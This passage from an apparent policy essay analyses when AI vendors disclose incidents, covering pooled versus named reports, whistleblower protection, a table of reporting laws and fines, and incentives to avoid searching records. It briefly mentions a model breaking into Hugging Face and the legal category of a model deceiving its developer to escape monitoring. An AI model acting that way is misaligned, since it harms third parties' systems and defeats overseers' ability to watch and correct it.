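But leaving out names can cause the run it is meant to prevent. Suppose four equally large vendors each have an expected incident rate of 5% a year, and a pooled report shows that one unnamed vendor's rate is really 30%. Customers of all four should now expect a rate of 11.25%. If an incident does 20 units of harm, b falls by 1.25 for everyone. Customers who started at 4 end up at 2.75, below the run threshold of 3, so all four vendors face a run. If the report names the vendor, b falls to −1 for its own customers, who can switch, and stays at 4 for everyone else.

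The three innocent vendors would also have good reason to prove that the report was not about them, which would soon expose the fourth. Pooling therefore seems better for describing common weaknesses than for reporting one company's incident.

### Protecting people who speak up

Protecting employees who report incidents makes discovery more likely. In the first example, the vendor chooses to disclose the incident if the chance of discovery rises from 20% to 27%, so the protection can work even if few employees ever use it.

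California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the most advanced AI models. It bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger to public authorities or to people in the company with the power to act. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. It doesn't expressly protect staff who talk to a private evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in Korbak's case. An amendment could protect staff who talk to evaluators the company has invited in.

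Of all the remedies, this one reduces public knowledge least, because it conceals nothing. The main risk is that managers respond by telling fewer employees about incidents. The company would then be worse at fixing them, and fewer people could report them.

### What the law required at the end of 2026

Several laws already require AI companies to report incidents, but mostly to officials rather than to the public:

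| Rule | Deadline for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases |
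| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office |
| US stock market rules on cyber incidents | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Everyone |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In practice, this postpones most incident reporting by the companies that make these systems.

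California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Officials may learn a good deal from the reports, but the state exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027, which will give customers almost no help in comparing vendors.

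California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.5 billion for a company with OpenAI's annual revenue of $50 billion. In the first example, a vendor with a 20% chance of discovery would disclose only if the fine were above 180, which is more than a third of the vendor's loss in a run. A fine of $1 million is close to zero on that scale, and with no fine the vendor would disclose only if the chance of discovery were above 41%.

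Stock market rules are the only ones in the table through which customers learn of incidents directly. They have applied to Anthropic since it went public in November 2026. But the duty to report cyber incidents concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it may not cover a model that breaks into someone else's. Companies also have no general duty to reveal bad news. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, although a misleading half-truth can.

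A strict duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose the vendor in the first example never searches its records. There is still a 20% chance that an outsider reveals the incident, but the vendor would then face no fine and only a 10% chance of a run, because it concealed nothing. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 70, or 14, compared with 54 for knowing and staying silent and 70 for knowing and disclosing. A higher fine for concealment would not change that cost. Lawmakers would have to require vendors to keep and search records of what their models do, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts, or to let an outside evaluator search instead.
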